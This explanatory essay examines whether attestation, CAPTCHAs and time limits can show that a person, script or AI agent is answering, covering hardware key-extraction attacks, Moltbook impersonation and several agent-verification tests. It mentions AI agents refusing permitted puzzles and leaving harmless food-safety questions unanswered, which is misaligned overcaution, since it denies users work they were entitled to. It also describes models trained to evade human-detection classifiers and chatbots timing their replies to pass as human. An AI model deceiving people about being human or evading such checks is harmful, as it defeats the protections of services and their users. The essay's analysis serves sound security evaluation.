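An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key no longer needs to relay anything, because software on any computer can use the key to sign whatever measurement the verifier expects. Dhar and colleagues warned in 2018 that SGX attestation keys had leaked. As with the exported AI chips, timing the replies is not enough once someone has the key.

In 2025 researchers published several attacks that used physical access to the connection between a processor and its memory. One of them, TEE.fail, monitored changes in the encrypted data passing to and from DDR5, the current type of server memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), this recovered a complete certification key from Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. Intel's system uses that key to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Another attack, Battering RAM, used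 a cheap device placed between the processor and older DDR4 memory.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack from May 2026 that used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys. The attack needs no physical access, so a locked data centre isn't enough to protect these keys.

*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the physical attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude such attacks from what the technology promises to prevent. That is a fair description of the design, which relies on the company hosting the machine not to tamper with the hardware, even though it treats that company's management software as untrusted. But the design offers little assurance to someone checking a stranger's machine, since the stranger has physical access to it.

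The value of a signature therefore depends a lot on who has the machine. A report from a well-run data centre, on a processor with no known way to extract the key, is still strong evidence of what the machine loaded, but the same report from an unknown owner is much weaker evidence. TEE Anchor tries to show who has the machine through endorsements from the organisation that runs the hardware, and it makes that organisation responsible for physical security. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) similarly aims to establish that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. If the travel firm learned that the supposed airline agent was in a reputable data centre, it would have more reason to believe a signature on the agent's code, but it would still need to know which code the airline uses.

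### Which model's weights are loaded?

Language models often run on much the same code and differ mainly in their weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model. SAGE tested whether the verifier could detect altered checksum code and how much the protection slowed other programs, including a neural network with about 79,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Neither SAGE nor Pioneer tested whether timing could establish which model's weights a GPU had loaded.

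A customer who owns the weights could send them to the GPU over the encrypted channel that SAGE sets up after the timed check, and would then know which weights the GPU had loaded. But an AI company's customers usually don't have the weights. Pioneer's second step, in which the checked program hashes a larger one, could in principle also apply to weights, but the customer would need a trustworthy reference hash for the advertised model. The customer would also have to assume that the company had not altered its hardware, because neither SAGE nor Pioneer protects against that.

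Hardware attestation has a related limit. The chip's initial measurement may not include the model's weights, because a server commonly loads them from storage after the protected program has started. The chip's signature is evidence about the weights only if the chip measured them too, or if the measured program checks their hash before using them.

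## Can a time limit show that a person is answering?

A person has no code to hash and no signing key, so a website that wants to admit only people cannot use attestation. It usually sets a CAPTCHA, a task that is meant to be harder for programs than for people. A CAPTCHA needs replacing as soon as somebody writes a program that solves it, whereas the mathematical problem behind a time-lock puzzle may stay hard for decades.

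The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters. By 2014, automated tools could read these with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), and websites had begun to use picture grids, sliders and small games as well. To find out how people cope with the current kinds, the researchers inspected 200 popular websites, chose ten types of CAPTCHA, and had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 puzzles. They then compared the results with the fastest published attacks they could find.

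| CAPTCHA | People, seconds | People, correct | Bots, seconds | Bots, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | unknown | 5.3 | 96% |
| Picture grid (hCAPTCHA) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Picture grid (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | unclear | 1.4 | 100% |

The bots were more accurate than people wherever the two can be compared, and usually faster, though conditions differed because the bot figures come from several studies on different machines. The figures for reading text also understate people's accuracy. They measure how often participants who saw the same image gave the same answer, and ignoring capital letters raises that to 73–93%. The paper reports human accuracy of 71–85% on the checkbox, but those are also the shares of participants whom Google showed only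 the checkbox, so they probably don't reflect mistakes.

### Why a shorter deadline does not help

The best bots solve distorted-text tests at least as fast as people do, so a time limit that people can meet won't keep those bots out. Cutting a website's limit from 30 seconds to 10 would turn away many human visitors without stopping any of those bots.

Human and bot times overlapped only for reCAPTCHA's picture grids. A 17-second limit might have stopped the bot in the table, which took 17.5 seconds, but it would also have stopped a lot of people, and the bot's owner could have bought a faster computer.

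A tight limit would also be unfair to some visitors. Solving times rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. Participants who solved the CAPTCHA while creating an account took 26.7% longer on average than those who had signed up only to solve CAPTCHAs. A deadline based on laboratory times would therefore probably be too short for a real website.

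A website could instead reject answers that arrive too quickly, but a program can wait. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, built the waiting into their experiment. Each participant exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The programs sent every message after a delay, in seconds, of about

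1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + a random pause

The second term simulates typing time, the third reading time, and the random pause thinking time. The typing and reading rates also vary slightly from message to message. A 20-character reply to a 40-character question would arrive after 1 + 6 + 1.2 = 8.2 seconds, plus the pause.

Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. The delays alone can't explain this, because ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, had the same delays and was picked in only 23% of its games. Jones and Bergen ran no games without delays, so their results don't show how much the delays helped. But an instant reply of several sentences would have been an obvious sign of a machine, and a short formula was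 enough to remove it.

### What current models can solve

If timing can't separate people from programs, a CAPTCHA depends entirely on tasks that programs get wrong, and such tasks have become scarce. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) found no statistically significant difference between the number of puzzles a bot and a person had to solve before Google's system let them through.

Puzzles that involve dragging, counting or clicking in sequence stayed hard for AI agents a little longer. In May 2025, the best agents in *Open CaptchaWorld* still trailed people by 53.3 percentage points on 20 types of puzzle. About a year later, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types in *HLL*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% overall, including all the distorted text and 98% of the sliders. Its weakest result was 55.5%, for clicking icons in a given order. The two sets of puzzles differ, so the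 scores aren't directly comparable, but the change is too large to come mainly from the choice of puzzles.

By November 2026, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had described existing CAPTCHA benchmarks as "largely solved". It introduced 125 new puzzles that require understanding three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa round a corner in a corridor. The best model tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. People solved 94.1% and took 33.1 seconds on average. These people were three of the paper's authors who had not helped make the puzzles, so ordinary website visitors might do worse.

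A 20-point gap is useful to researchers but gives a website little basis for telling people from models. Suppose the site requires three correct solutions in a row, and success on one puzzle doesn't affect the next. It would turn away about one person in six (1 − 0.941³ ≈ 17%) and still admit GPT-6 Astra about 41% of the time, and the model's operator could try again after a failure.

A deadline could matter more for these puzzles because some models solve more of them when they reason for longer, but it would mostly exclude models that already fail most of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.4% at its highest. Ding and colleagues set no time limit and don't report how long the models took, but they did count the tokens, or pieces of text, used for reasoning. At a medium setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3, which solved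 32%, averaged 24,015. At 100 tokens a second, that reasoning would take about three seconds for GPT-6 Astra and four minutes for Kimi K3. Taking and reading screenshots would add to both times.

The gap may not last long either. A website needs a program that makes a new puzzle for every visitor, or bots could memorise the answers. The same program can produce unlimited training examples. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 solved examples, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly higher than that of Kimi K3, a model more than 250 times its size.

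### A fresh task in every time window

Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, use time limits for a different purpose, which is to stop one operator from running a large number of accounts. In their design, each account has to solve a short task in every time window, perhaps once an hour, or it becomes inactive. They make four assumptions:

- Within the deadline, a person nearly always solves the task and a program rarely does.
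- Each task belongs to one account and one time window, so nobody can use the solution anywhere else.
- Late answers don't count, which prevents anyone from building up a stock of solutions.
- One person can solve only a limited number of tasks, h, in each window.

An operator with m helpers can then keep at most m × h accounts active. To double that limit, the operator has to hire twice as many helpers and pay them all in every window. The scheme assumes that operators will forward tasks to hired workers. It is meant to make each account require some human effort, whoever supplies it.

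The cost depends on h, for which the paper gives no value. If the tasks take 10 seconds each and come up at different times during the hour, one worker could handle 360 accounts. At the roughly $8 an hour that Searles and colleagues paid their participants, each account would cost just over two cents an hour. That would discourage someone who wanted a million idle accounts, but probably not someone who needed a few hundred to swing a vote.

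The paper tested the first assumption on 30 people, who each tried 20 tasks of every type, with deadlines of 5 to 30 seconds. It also ran 100 trials of each task type on each of several publicly available models that can interpret images, but doesn't name the models.

| Task | People, success | People, seconds | Models, success | Models, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a distorted picture | 92% | 6.2 | 12% | 18.4 |
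| Solve a short reasoning problem | 85% | 11.8 | 18% | 22.1 |
| Speak or move on request | 100% | 8.1 | about 0% | – |
| Follow moving targets | 95% | 14.5 | about 0% | – |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers used the models' standard interfaces with no special preparation. A model that only returns text can't read a phrase aloud, but an attacker would connect it to a speech synthesiser. Maleki and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover custom equipment or attackers who combine people with AI.

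The models' slowness probably matters a great deal in the first two rows, since the authors attribute a significant share of failures in several task families to response time alone. A test that relies on this slowness is fragile, because a model twice as fast would answer the reasoning problems in about 11 seconds, slightly sooner than the average person.

The proof that costs rise with the number of accounts also treats the programs' successes as negligible, but a success rate of 18% isn't negligible. Someone with 1,000 accounts could leave every reasoning task to a model and keep about 180 accounts active in each window without hiring anyone. The authors call their results illustrative and expect the system's operators to switch to new kinds of task as models improve, so the scheme works only while someone keeps finding such tasks.

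### Everyone at the same moment

Idena, a blockchain network that started in August 2019, is designed to bring h down to one by testing all its members at once. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) describes the process. Members attend a scheduled online session and solve puzzles made by other members. In a typical puzzle, the same few pictures appear in two orders, and the member chooses the order that tells a story. Members then create puzzles for the next session. Newcomers need an invitation, and members earn the network's cryptocurrency at every session.

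The test relies only on the assumption that a person can't be in two places at once, which is much safer than assuming that people are faster than machines. The time limit still has to be fairly tight. If an honest member needs two minutes for the puzzles and the session allows five, a quick person with two computers can validate two accounts.

However, simultaneous sessions do not stop programs. The review argued in 2020 that Idena proved personhood because no existing AI could solve its puzzles. An operator with software that can solve the puzzles could run a thousand copies and enter a thousand accounts in one session.

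Even if the puzzles still kept AI out, an operator could pay a hundred recruits to attend for a few minutes, keep the keys to their accounts and cast all their votes, as in an authentication farm. The operator would profit if a session's rewards were more than the recruits' pay. The review reports that Idena had validated 4,012 identities, but this doesn't show how many people controlled them.

### Asking a caller to sing

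A phone caller may well be a person, but one using software to speak in somebody else's voice. Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, proposed asking suspicious callers to do something that voice-changing software handled badly, such as singing, humming a tune, clapping while talking or speaking with a particular emotion. The software of the time was trained on ordinary speech and tended to distort other sounds.

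The system first records the caller saying their name, then gives an instruction and plays a tone. It checks whether the response sounds real, whether the voice matches the earlier recording, whether the caller did the task, and whether the first sound came within about a second of the tone. Without the voice match, an attacker could switch the software off and sing in their own voice. Voice matching worked less well for humming and coughing, which reveal little about a speaker's identity.

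The researchers recorded 20 volunteers and converted their responses with StarGANv2-VC, the most convincing of five voice changers they tried. The system classified between 91% and 100% of responses correctly, depending on the task, and wrongly rejected at most 2.3% of genuine ones. The best detector that used only ordinary speech had an accuracy of 71%.

They didn't evaluate the one-second limit. It was meant to exclude slower programs, which can process a whole recording at once and might produce a better imitation. The real-time voice changers they were worried about could all meet the limit, because they define these as programs that add no more than a second of delay.

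That protection gets weaker as good conversion gets faster. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a follow-up study of how well the system resists attack, noted that voice converters could produce high-quality audio "in a remarkably short time". Yasur and colleagues had warned that future software might not share the limitations they relied on. They expected some limitations to persist for a while, particularly the shortage of training data, since an attacker can find recordings of most executives talking but very few recordings of them singing. The 91–100% results are therefore best read as a measurement of one voice changer from 2021.

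### Judging how someone solved it

A program may give the same answer as a person but reach it differently. Song and colleagues tested this by accepting a correct solution only if the record of clicks and drags also fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight types of puzzle that had such checks, the pass rate fell from 88% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 71% to 45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main results include no human scores, so it isn't clear how many people would also fail the checks.

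In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each task took less than a minute. In one of them, the player draws ten cards from four decks with different risks. The researchers recorded the player's winnings and how often the player stayed with a deck after a win or left it after a loss.

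On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. For those tasks, the researchers trained one classifier on the scores alone and another on how each run unfolded. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent, which is 0.5 for guessing. The first classifier had an AUC of 0.55 and the second 0.88. Most of the measures the second classifier used describe choices and clicks, not speed, so an agent couldn't match them just by adding pauses.

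Three of the four authors work for the company behind Proof of Human, a commercial system for recognising people online, so they have an interest in showing that the method works. But they also tried to defeat it by training open models of five sizes to behave like people on three of the tasks. They then counted how many runs a classifier accepted as human.

| What the model had learned to match | Runs accepted as human |
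|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary frontier agents) | 20% or less |
| The measures that the classifier used | 66% |
| Other measures from the same task | 39% |
| Measures from a different task | 20% |

The figures for trained models are averages over the five sizes. The largest model got 90.5% of its runs accepted after training on the classifier's own measures. Roundtable acknowledges in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that the difference between people and agents "disappears" when the model has both the measures and the scoring objective. It concludes that the test is robust as long as an attacker doesn't have them.

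That may be hard to guarantee for a test in wide use. Attackers can run it thousands of times and learn from which attempts succeed, and the psychology behind the tasks is in textbooks. The company could keep changing the tasks, as the paper suggests, but even at the lowest success rate in the table, a model could get in by retrying. With a 20% chance per attempt and five independent attempts, it would get in about two times in three.

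Even a perfect classifier would show only whether a person was answering during the minute of the task. A person could draw the ten cards, pass, and then let an agent take over the browser.

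## Can a time limit show that an AI agent is answering?

Some websites are meant to admit AI agents and keep people out. Moltbook, a forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026, lets only AI agents post and vote, though people may read it. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Schlicht and his own agent built it as a place for bots to spend their spare time together.

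The software developer Simon Willison describes how an owner who wants an agent to join tells it to read a page of instructions on the site. The agent registers a name and receives an API key, along with a link for its owner. The owner follows the link and posts a message on X to claim the agent. Anyone with the key can then post by sending the site an ordinary web request.

People soon did so themselves. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that a person could publish a post as an "agent" with one basic request, and that the site had no way to check whether an AI was involved. The site also did not limit registrations, and Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own agent register a million accounts. The site's database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each.

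Anyone who found a key in the site's public code could access that database, which contained every agent's API key. Until Wiz alerted the site, an outsider could therefore post as any agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* argues that weak verification and poor key handling together made large-scale impersonation possible.

Even without impostors, it was hard to say what counted as an agent's post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Huamani that the site probably had some text written by people, some by AI, and some by AI on topics people had chosen. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, relays the point that the agents do only what people prompt them to do. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that there was "definitely no definition for an authentic AI".

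### Lobster arithmetic

Under a test Moltbook introduced in February 2026, the site can hold back an agent's post, comment or new community and reply with an arithmetic problem about lobsters. Every problem has two numbers and one operation, and the text is disguised with random capitals, stray symbols and broken words. In the example in Moltbook's instructions, a lobster swimming at twenty metres slows by five, and the correct answer is 15.00. The site publishes the submission when it receives the right answer.

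The time limits are probably too long to keep people out, although the instructions say that "only real AI agents with language understanding can pass". A person can probably decipher the lobster example in about ten seconds, and the site allows five minutes for a post or comment and 30 seconds for a new community. The puzzle may stop the simplest scripts, but programmers have published software, such as *moltbook-verify*, that solves it automatically. The site also exempts agents it already trusts.

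A shorter limit wouldn't show who wrote the post. The site sends the puzzle after receiving the text, and the answer doesn't depend on the text. A person could therefore write the post and have an agent solve the puzzle.

### Half a second for five hashes

Other developers chose much shorter limits. One of them, newtro, in *BOTCHA*, complained that platforms like Moltbook claimed to be for AI only but had "no enforcement". Their tests include:

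- Another project called BOTCHA, which gives the client 500 milliseconds to calculate five hashes. By default it also asks three reasoning questions, a kind of test for which it normally allows 30 seconds.
- Clawptcha, which asks for a click within 100 milliseconds of a button appearing, or exactly five seconds after a timer starts, to the nearest millisecond. Another of its tasks is to calculate five hashes in a row within a second.
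- Humanproof's *Reverse CAPTCHA API*, which allows three seconds for tasks such as writing out a 366-day calendar with calculated values for each day.
- imrobot, which has the client reverse and re-encode a random string in several steps, as Pechnicki, in *Why I Built a CAPTCHA That Only Bots Can Solve*, explains.

Almost no one could do these tasks in time unaided, but a short script could. A phone browser that computes 100,000 hashes a second can compute five in 0.05 milliseconds. Clicking a button or reversing a string is no harder for a program.

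The short limits are a bigger problem for AI agents. Xu and colleagues put a language model's usual speed at 50 to 200 tokens a second, so it can write at most about 100 tokens in half a second. In that time it would have to read BOTCHA's instructions, write a program to calculate the hashes, run it and send the results. Humanproof lists about half a second as an AI's time for the calendar, but a model writing the calendar itself would have about one token for every four days. In practice, an agent can pass only if it already has a suitable program, and that program then produces the answer.

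BOTCHA supplies such a program in its client library, which solves challenges automatically. Software that contains no language model can therefore pass the hash test. A script takes a fraction of a millisecond, while an agent seeing the test for the first time takes seconds, so a time limit between the two admits the script and rejects the agent.

Clawptcha advertises a pass rate of 99.97% for bots and 0.01% for people but describes no experiment behind either figure. One sample answer is "3,7", the factors of 21, which many schoolchildren could find in a second.

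ClawPrint recommends its timed challenges for when an agent is about to share keys or other credentials with another agent, much like the travel firm's situation. Its speed challenges allow 100 milliseconds. A guide from ClawKit, a directory of add-ons for agents, warns that network delays can make genuine agents fail. London and Sydney are about 17,000 km apart, so a signal through fibre takes at least 170 milliseconds to go there and back. The airline's real agent in Sydney could therefore never pass a speed challenge sent from London. An impostor in London with a script could pass, and the travel firm would then send the impostor the passport number.

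### Browser Use's experiment

A script has more trouble if it must first interpret the question. Agent Captcha describes its cryptographic steps in ordinary English. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed it and four other hobbyist projects, judged that a script with a simple language parser could still pass, because the steps are fixed.

Browser Use, a company whose software lets AI agents operate web browsers, tried a harder puzzle in spring 2026. It wanted agents to sign up for a free API key without their owners' help. According to Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot*, the system chose a type of maths problem, spelled out the numbers in a random language and garbled the text much as Moltbook did.

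The numbers in the published example are in Toki Pona, an invented language with a tiny vocabulary. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles an hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles an hour until they meet. They meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird flies

116 × 100/118 ≈ 98.31 miles

Some people could solve these puzzles, and some real agents failed them. In a Hacker News discussion, one commenter described waiting for a puzzle with Chinese numerals and working it out by hand, though an agent had to point out a mistake. Another said that their Claude Code refused the task because it appeared to breach Anthropic's usage policy, and a third reported that Gemma 4 went into an endless loop.

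In *Prove you are a robot*, the company's developer lukasec told commenters that a person using an agent was "fine", because the puzzle was mainly meant to stop scripts from collecting API keys in bulk. A colleague compared it to a "proof of compute" that would stop a simple program from claiming thousands of keys. Someone asked what would prevent the program's owner from calling a language model a thousand times instead, and got no reply.

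The comparison is good, and the puzzle has the same weakness as other proofs of work. If a model can solve one for a tenth of a cent, a thousand keys cost a dollar. That rate might deter someone who wants a million low-value keys, but a dollar is a small price for a thousand free accounts on a useful service.

By August 2026 the company had retired the experiment. According to the notice at the top of Secilmis's post, people should now create an API key and give it to their agent, though agents with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay automatically instead. The notice doesn't include a reason for the change, but a key ties each agent's use to an account, which is an obvious advantage for a company that offers free service.

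Similarly, BOTCHA now offers a registry where agents can use cryptographic keys to prove who they are, and it sells access without a puzzle for a tenth of a cent.

### Three rounds of reading

The timed reading test in *aCAPTCHA*, from March 2026, is a more careful attempt to exclude both scripts and people.

Xu and colleagues begin with the definition that Luttwak found missing. They score each party 1 or 0 on three abilities, depending on whether it can use each one within the time limit: action (here, sending web requests), reasoning about what it reads, and remembering earlier rounds. An agent has all three, written ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A script has only some of them, since it can send requests and store data but can't reason. A person has all three in principle but is too slow to use any of them in time, and so scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

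This definition ignores how a party works internally, so a script becomes an agent once it has the missing abilities. The paper excludes a program that only forwards text to a language model, on the grounds that it can't act. But such a program has to send web requests to fetch the questions and return the answers, and the test requires no other actions. The paper also accepts that a forwarding program with suitable tools would count as an agent.

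They also offer a proof that other parties will fail. The proof assumes that any party lacking one of the three abilities has at most a small chance, ε, of solving a challenge in time, and concludes that it has at most the same chance of passing the test. But passing the test means solving a challenge in time, so the conclusion restates the assumption. Only experiments can show whether ε is small.

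The three passages in a session are linked. The paper's sample first passage describes five enzymes with unusual readings. Four of the readings go away or have an innocent explanation, and the question is which enzyme is left. The answer is PFK1, but the passage also mentions an early report that blamed a different enzyme, to mislead anyone who stops reading too soon.

The second passage refers indirectly to the first, perhaps as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", so a party that has forgotten the first answer can't follow it. The third passage draws on both earlier ones. One wrong or late answer ends the session. The verifier measures the network's round-trip time as the connection opens and subtracts it from the response time, so this test is fairer to distant agents than ClawPrint's.

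Xu and colleagues regard scripts as excluded by the test's design, and didn't try the test on any. Their instructions for generating passages call for synonyms and scattered clues, to defeat programs that match keywords. The sample doesn't entirely follow these instructions. Its question is about a deviation that "persisted across multiple independent replicates", and the sentence about PFK1 describes a "persistent deviation across three independent replicate assays". A program that looked for the sentence with wording most similar to the question's might well choose the right one. Xu and colleagues do acknowledge that badly written passages could let scripts in.

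A script could also pass if it had a list of the answers. The trial used 20 sets of three passages, with three questions for each passage. Choosing one question per passage gives 20 × 3³ = 540 possible sessions, but a script would need only 180 answers to cover them all. Operators therefore have to keep writing new passages and retire any that become known.

### How long a person would need

To calculate how long a person needs, the paper adds the times for reading, deciding and typing:

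T_human ≥ L/R_read + T_decide + A/R_type

L is the length of the passage and A the length of the answer, both in tokens. The paper takes a reading speed, R_read, of 5 tokens a second, a decision time, T_decide, of 0.35 seconds, and a typing speed, R_type, of 0.9 tokens a second. With an average passage of 682 tokens and an answer of 10, this gives

682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

That is nearly ten times the 15-second limit and 21 times the agent's median of 7.1 seconds.

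Xu and colleagues call 148 seconds a strict lower bound because it allows no time for thinking or rereading. But it uses the average passage and roughly the average reading speed, so a fast reader with a short passage could beat it, as some of the paper's own simulated people do. The same formula gives much lower figures with less typical values, all of which come from the paper except the two-token answer:

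| Passage and reader | Reading | Deciding | Typing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average passage, average reader, 10-token answer | 136.4 s | 0.35 s | 11.1 s | 148 s |
| Shortest passage, average reader, 10-token answer | 70.4 s | 0.35 s | 11.1 s | 82 s |
| Shortest passage, fast reader, 2-token answer | 52.8 s | 0.35 s | 2.2 s | 55 s |

The fast reader reads 300 words a minute, which the paper gives as the limit for full comprehension. Because the question comes with the passage, someone could go faster by skimming for the relevant sentence.

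Even 55 seconds is more than three times the limit, and a person would have to succeed three rounds in a row. People working alone would therefore very likely fail, though according to the paper, a trial with real people would strengthen the case.

The corresponding formula for agents was less accurate. It predicts that agents will be more than 100 times as fast as people, but the ratio in the trial was only 21. The formula allows under a second for reading the passage and 20 to 50 milliseconds for each token of the answer, so a ten-token answer should take a second or two. Claude Code ran at a high effort setting and probably spent most of its 7.1 seconds on reasoning, which the formula leaves out.

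### How often the agent passed

Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent completed all three rounds reliably. Their own figures suggest that it often didn't.

Twenty complete sessions would contain 60 rounds, but the trial recorded 47 because, according to the paper, some sessions ended early on wrong answers. A session loses two rounds if it ends in the first and one if it ends in the second. If the count is complete, at least 7 sessions must have ended before the third round to account for the 13 missing rounds, so at most 13 of the 20 sessions (65%) can have passed. The number could be as low as 7 if all the early endings came in the second round, and lower if the agent also got third-round questions wrong.

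The paper still reports a pass rate of 90% at the 15-second limit, because it counts only the two sessions with a late round as failures. A session that ended with a quick wrong answer counts as a pass.

A rough estimate of the true rate assumes that the agent has the same chance, p, of passing each round. An average session then lasts 1 + p + p² rounds. Setting this equal to 47/20 gives p ≈ 0.765, so the chance of passing all three rounds is p³ ≈ 0.45. By this estimate, the test rejected a genuine agent more than half the time.

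Some of the rejected answers may have been correct but written in an unexpected form, because the verifier compares each answer with the expected text, ignoring capitalization. Allowing another attempt would admit more agents, but it would also give scripts and people another chance to pass.

The trial was favourable to the agent in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the passages and also powered the copy of Claude Code that answered the questions. The paper's list of contributions mentions trials with several language models, but the paper reports results for only this one, so it provides no evidence about agents with slower or weaker models. The authors expect that such agents might miss the deadline.

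The 15-second limit is also strange, because it is just below the paper's recommended range of 16 to 89 seconds. Increasing it to 30 seconds, the limit in one of the paper's examples, would probably have prevented the late answers without helping anyone who had to read the passages unaided. It wouldn't have prevented the wrong answers.

### A person with an agent

A longer limit helps a person who pastes the passages into a chatbot. If the model takes 7.1 seconds, a 15-second limit leaves about 8 seconds in each round for copying and pasting, a 30-second limit leaves about 23, and an 89-second limit leaves about 82, which is plenty. The upper part of the recommended range is therefore safe only against people working alone.

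A strict limit might stop people from copying and pasting, but a person can still give the whole test to an agent. Several commenters made this objection to Browser Use's puzzle, and one added that a person could use the key the agent obtained. BOTCHA openly allows this. An agent that passes receives a link to give to its owner, who can click it to get the same access in a browser.

Xu and colleagues count this combination as an agent and accept that the test cannot exclude a person whose tools supply all three abilities. Their position is consistent, and it would satisfy Browser Use, which didn't mind people using agents. It is less satisfactory for a forum like Moltbook, where someone posing as a bot could have an agent pass the test and then post whatever they liked.

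Three correct answers within 15 seconds each are good evidence that a language model very probably took part in answering, provided the passages are new and well written. But a pass doesn't show that the agent was acting on its own or that it will be the one using the access afterwards. A failure is weak evidence that the other party is not an agent, since Claude Code seems to have failed about half the time.

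The paper also sketches a two-way version, in which agents test each other. Suppose the travel firm's agent gives this test to the agent claiming to represent the airline and receives three correct answers, each in about seven seconds. An impostor with a subscription to Claude Code could produce the same answers in the same time.

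## Can behaviour over a whole session tell people, scripts and agents apart?

A challenge tests a client for a few seconds, but a service may deal with that client for hours. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) proposes an active test, in which the client has to answer a question, and a passive test, in which the service records how the client behaves during an ordinary visit. Both are mainly meant to tell AI agents from scripts, which can flood a service with junk at almost no cost.

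### Questions about generated reports

Xu and Li had a language model prepare a library on subjects such as food safety and clinical trials, with 40 report templates, 208 names to put in them and 291 questions. To make a challenge, the verifier picks a template and fills its gaps with random names and values. A short program attached to each question computes the answer from those values, so the verifier never has to interpret the report. The client receives only the finished text and the question.

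The paper's example is a 624-word laboratory report on six substances. The question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves a biological activity. The answer is CXCR4, because the report gives 8.35 for CXCR4 and 0.14 for GABA-A, among dozens of other numbers.

Eight language models each answered 100 such questions and got 772 of the 800 right. Their scores ranged from 85% to 100%, and their median times from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Two of the 28 failures were food-safety questions that Claude Haiku 5.5 left unanswered because of a safety filter.

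Two scripts scored 21% and 4%, typically taking three milliseconds or less. The test has no time limit, and adding one wouldn't help tell scripts from models, because the scripts are hundreds of times faster. The evidence comes entirely from the answers, and asking three questions would strengthen it. If the results are independent, the better script would get all three right about 1% of the time, and an average model about 90%.

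But these scripts were fairly crude. One looked for text close to words from the question, and the other looked for a few fixed patterns. Twenty of the 100 questions compare two named things, so guessing between the names at random would get about ten of those right. The example also needs less understanding than its length suggests, because the report states each receptor's name and IC50 together in one short sentence. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple programs can solve.

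They also acknowledge that anyone who knew the library could write fixed rules for it, and advise keeping it secret and replacing it regularly. If all 40 templates come up equally often, a client needs about 170 challenges on average to see them all. A busy service might therefore need new templates often.

### One pass, many actions

The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per challenge. Xu and Li compare this to the attention a CAPTCHA takes from a person, and hope it will make large-scale abuse more expensive. However, a program can call a language model once to pass the challenge and then run the rest of the session on fixed rules. If one pass allows 1,000 posts, the average falls to less than two tokens per post.

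The service could instead set a challenge before every post. An honest agent that posted 1,000 times would then use more than 1.6 million tokens and spend over half an hour answering questions, at the speed of a typical model in the trial. Xu and Li propose a compromise in which each pass applies to one client and certain actions, and expires after a set time or number of uses. They don't test how strict those limits should be.

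They also propose an "AgentScore" from 0 to 100. A client scores 100 if it passes a challenge or presents a verified declaration that it is an agent, and its behaviour counts only if it has done neither. This seems the wrong way round, because a script using an agent's authenticated identity would score 100. So would a client that passed one challenge and then behaved exactly like a script, even though its behaviour is the evidence most likely to reveal the switch.

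### Watching a visit to a shop

For the passive test, Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to an experimental shopping website by 12 people, six script configurations and three AI agents. Each visit involved one of three tasks, such as putting two different wireless mice in the basket for no more than $30 in total. Some scripts imitated people by sending mouse movements and keystrokes through the operating system. Others used the same browser software as the agents.

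The three groups made their requests to the site at quite different rates:

| Median per visit | People | Scripts | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first to last request | 39.4 s | 4.4 s | 43.6 s |
| Gap between requests | 0.6 s | 0.4 s | 3.2 s |

The agents' longer gaps probably include the time the model takes to choose its next action. But Xu and Li consider these timing patterns unreliable because they are easy to alter. A script can wait three seconds between requests, just as a chatbot can delay its replies to seem human.

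Xu and Li therefore gave four standard classifiers 40 measurements, including the size of the browser window, the number of clicks, the order of clicks and scrolls, and the length of pauses. They trained the classifiers on two of the three shopping tasks and tested them on the other, repeating this until each task had been used as the test. Average accuracy was 95.8%. One classifier labelled all 600 test visits correctly, and the others got 593, 554 and 553 right. Labelling every visit a script would have been 60% accurate. Timing improved the results a good deal, and only the counts of requests, clicks and other actions improved them more.

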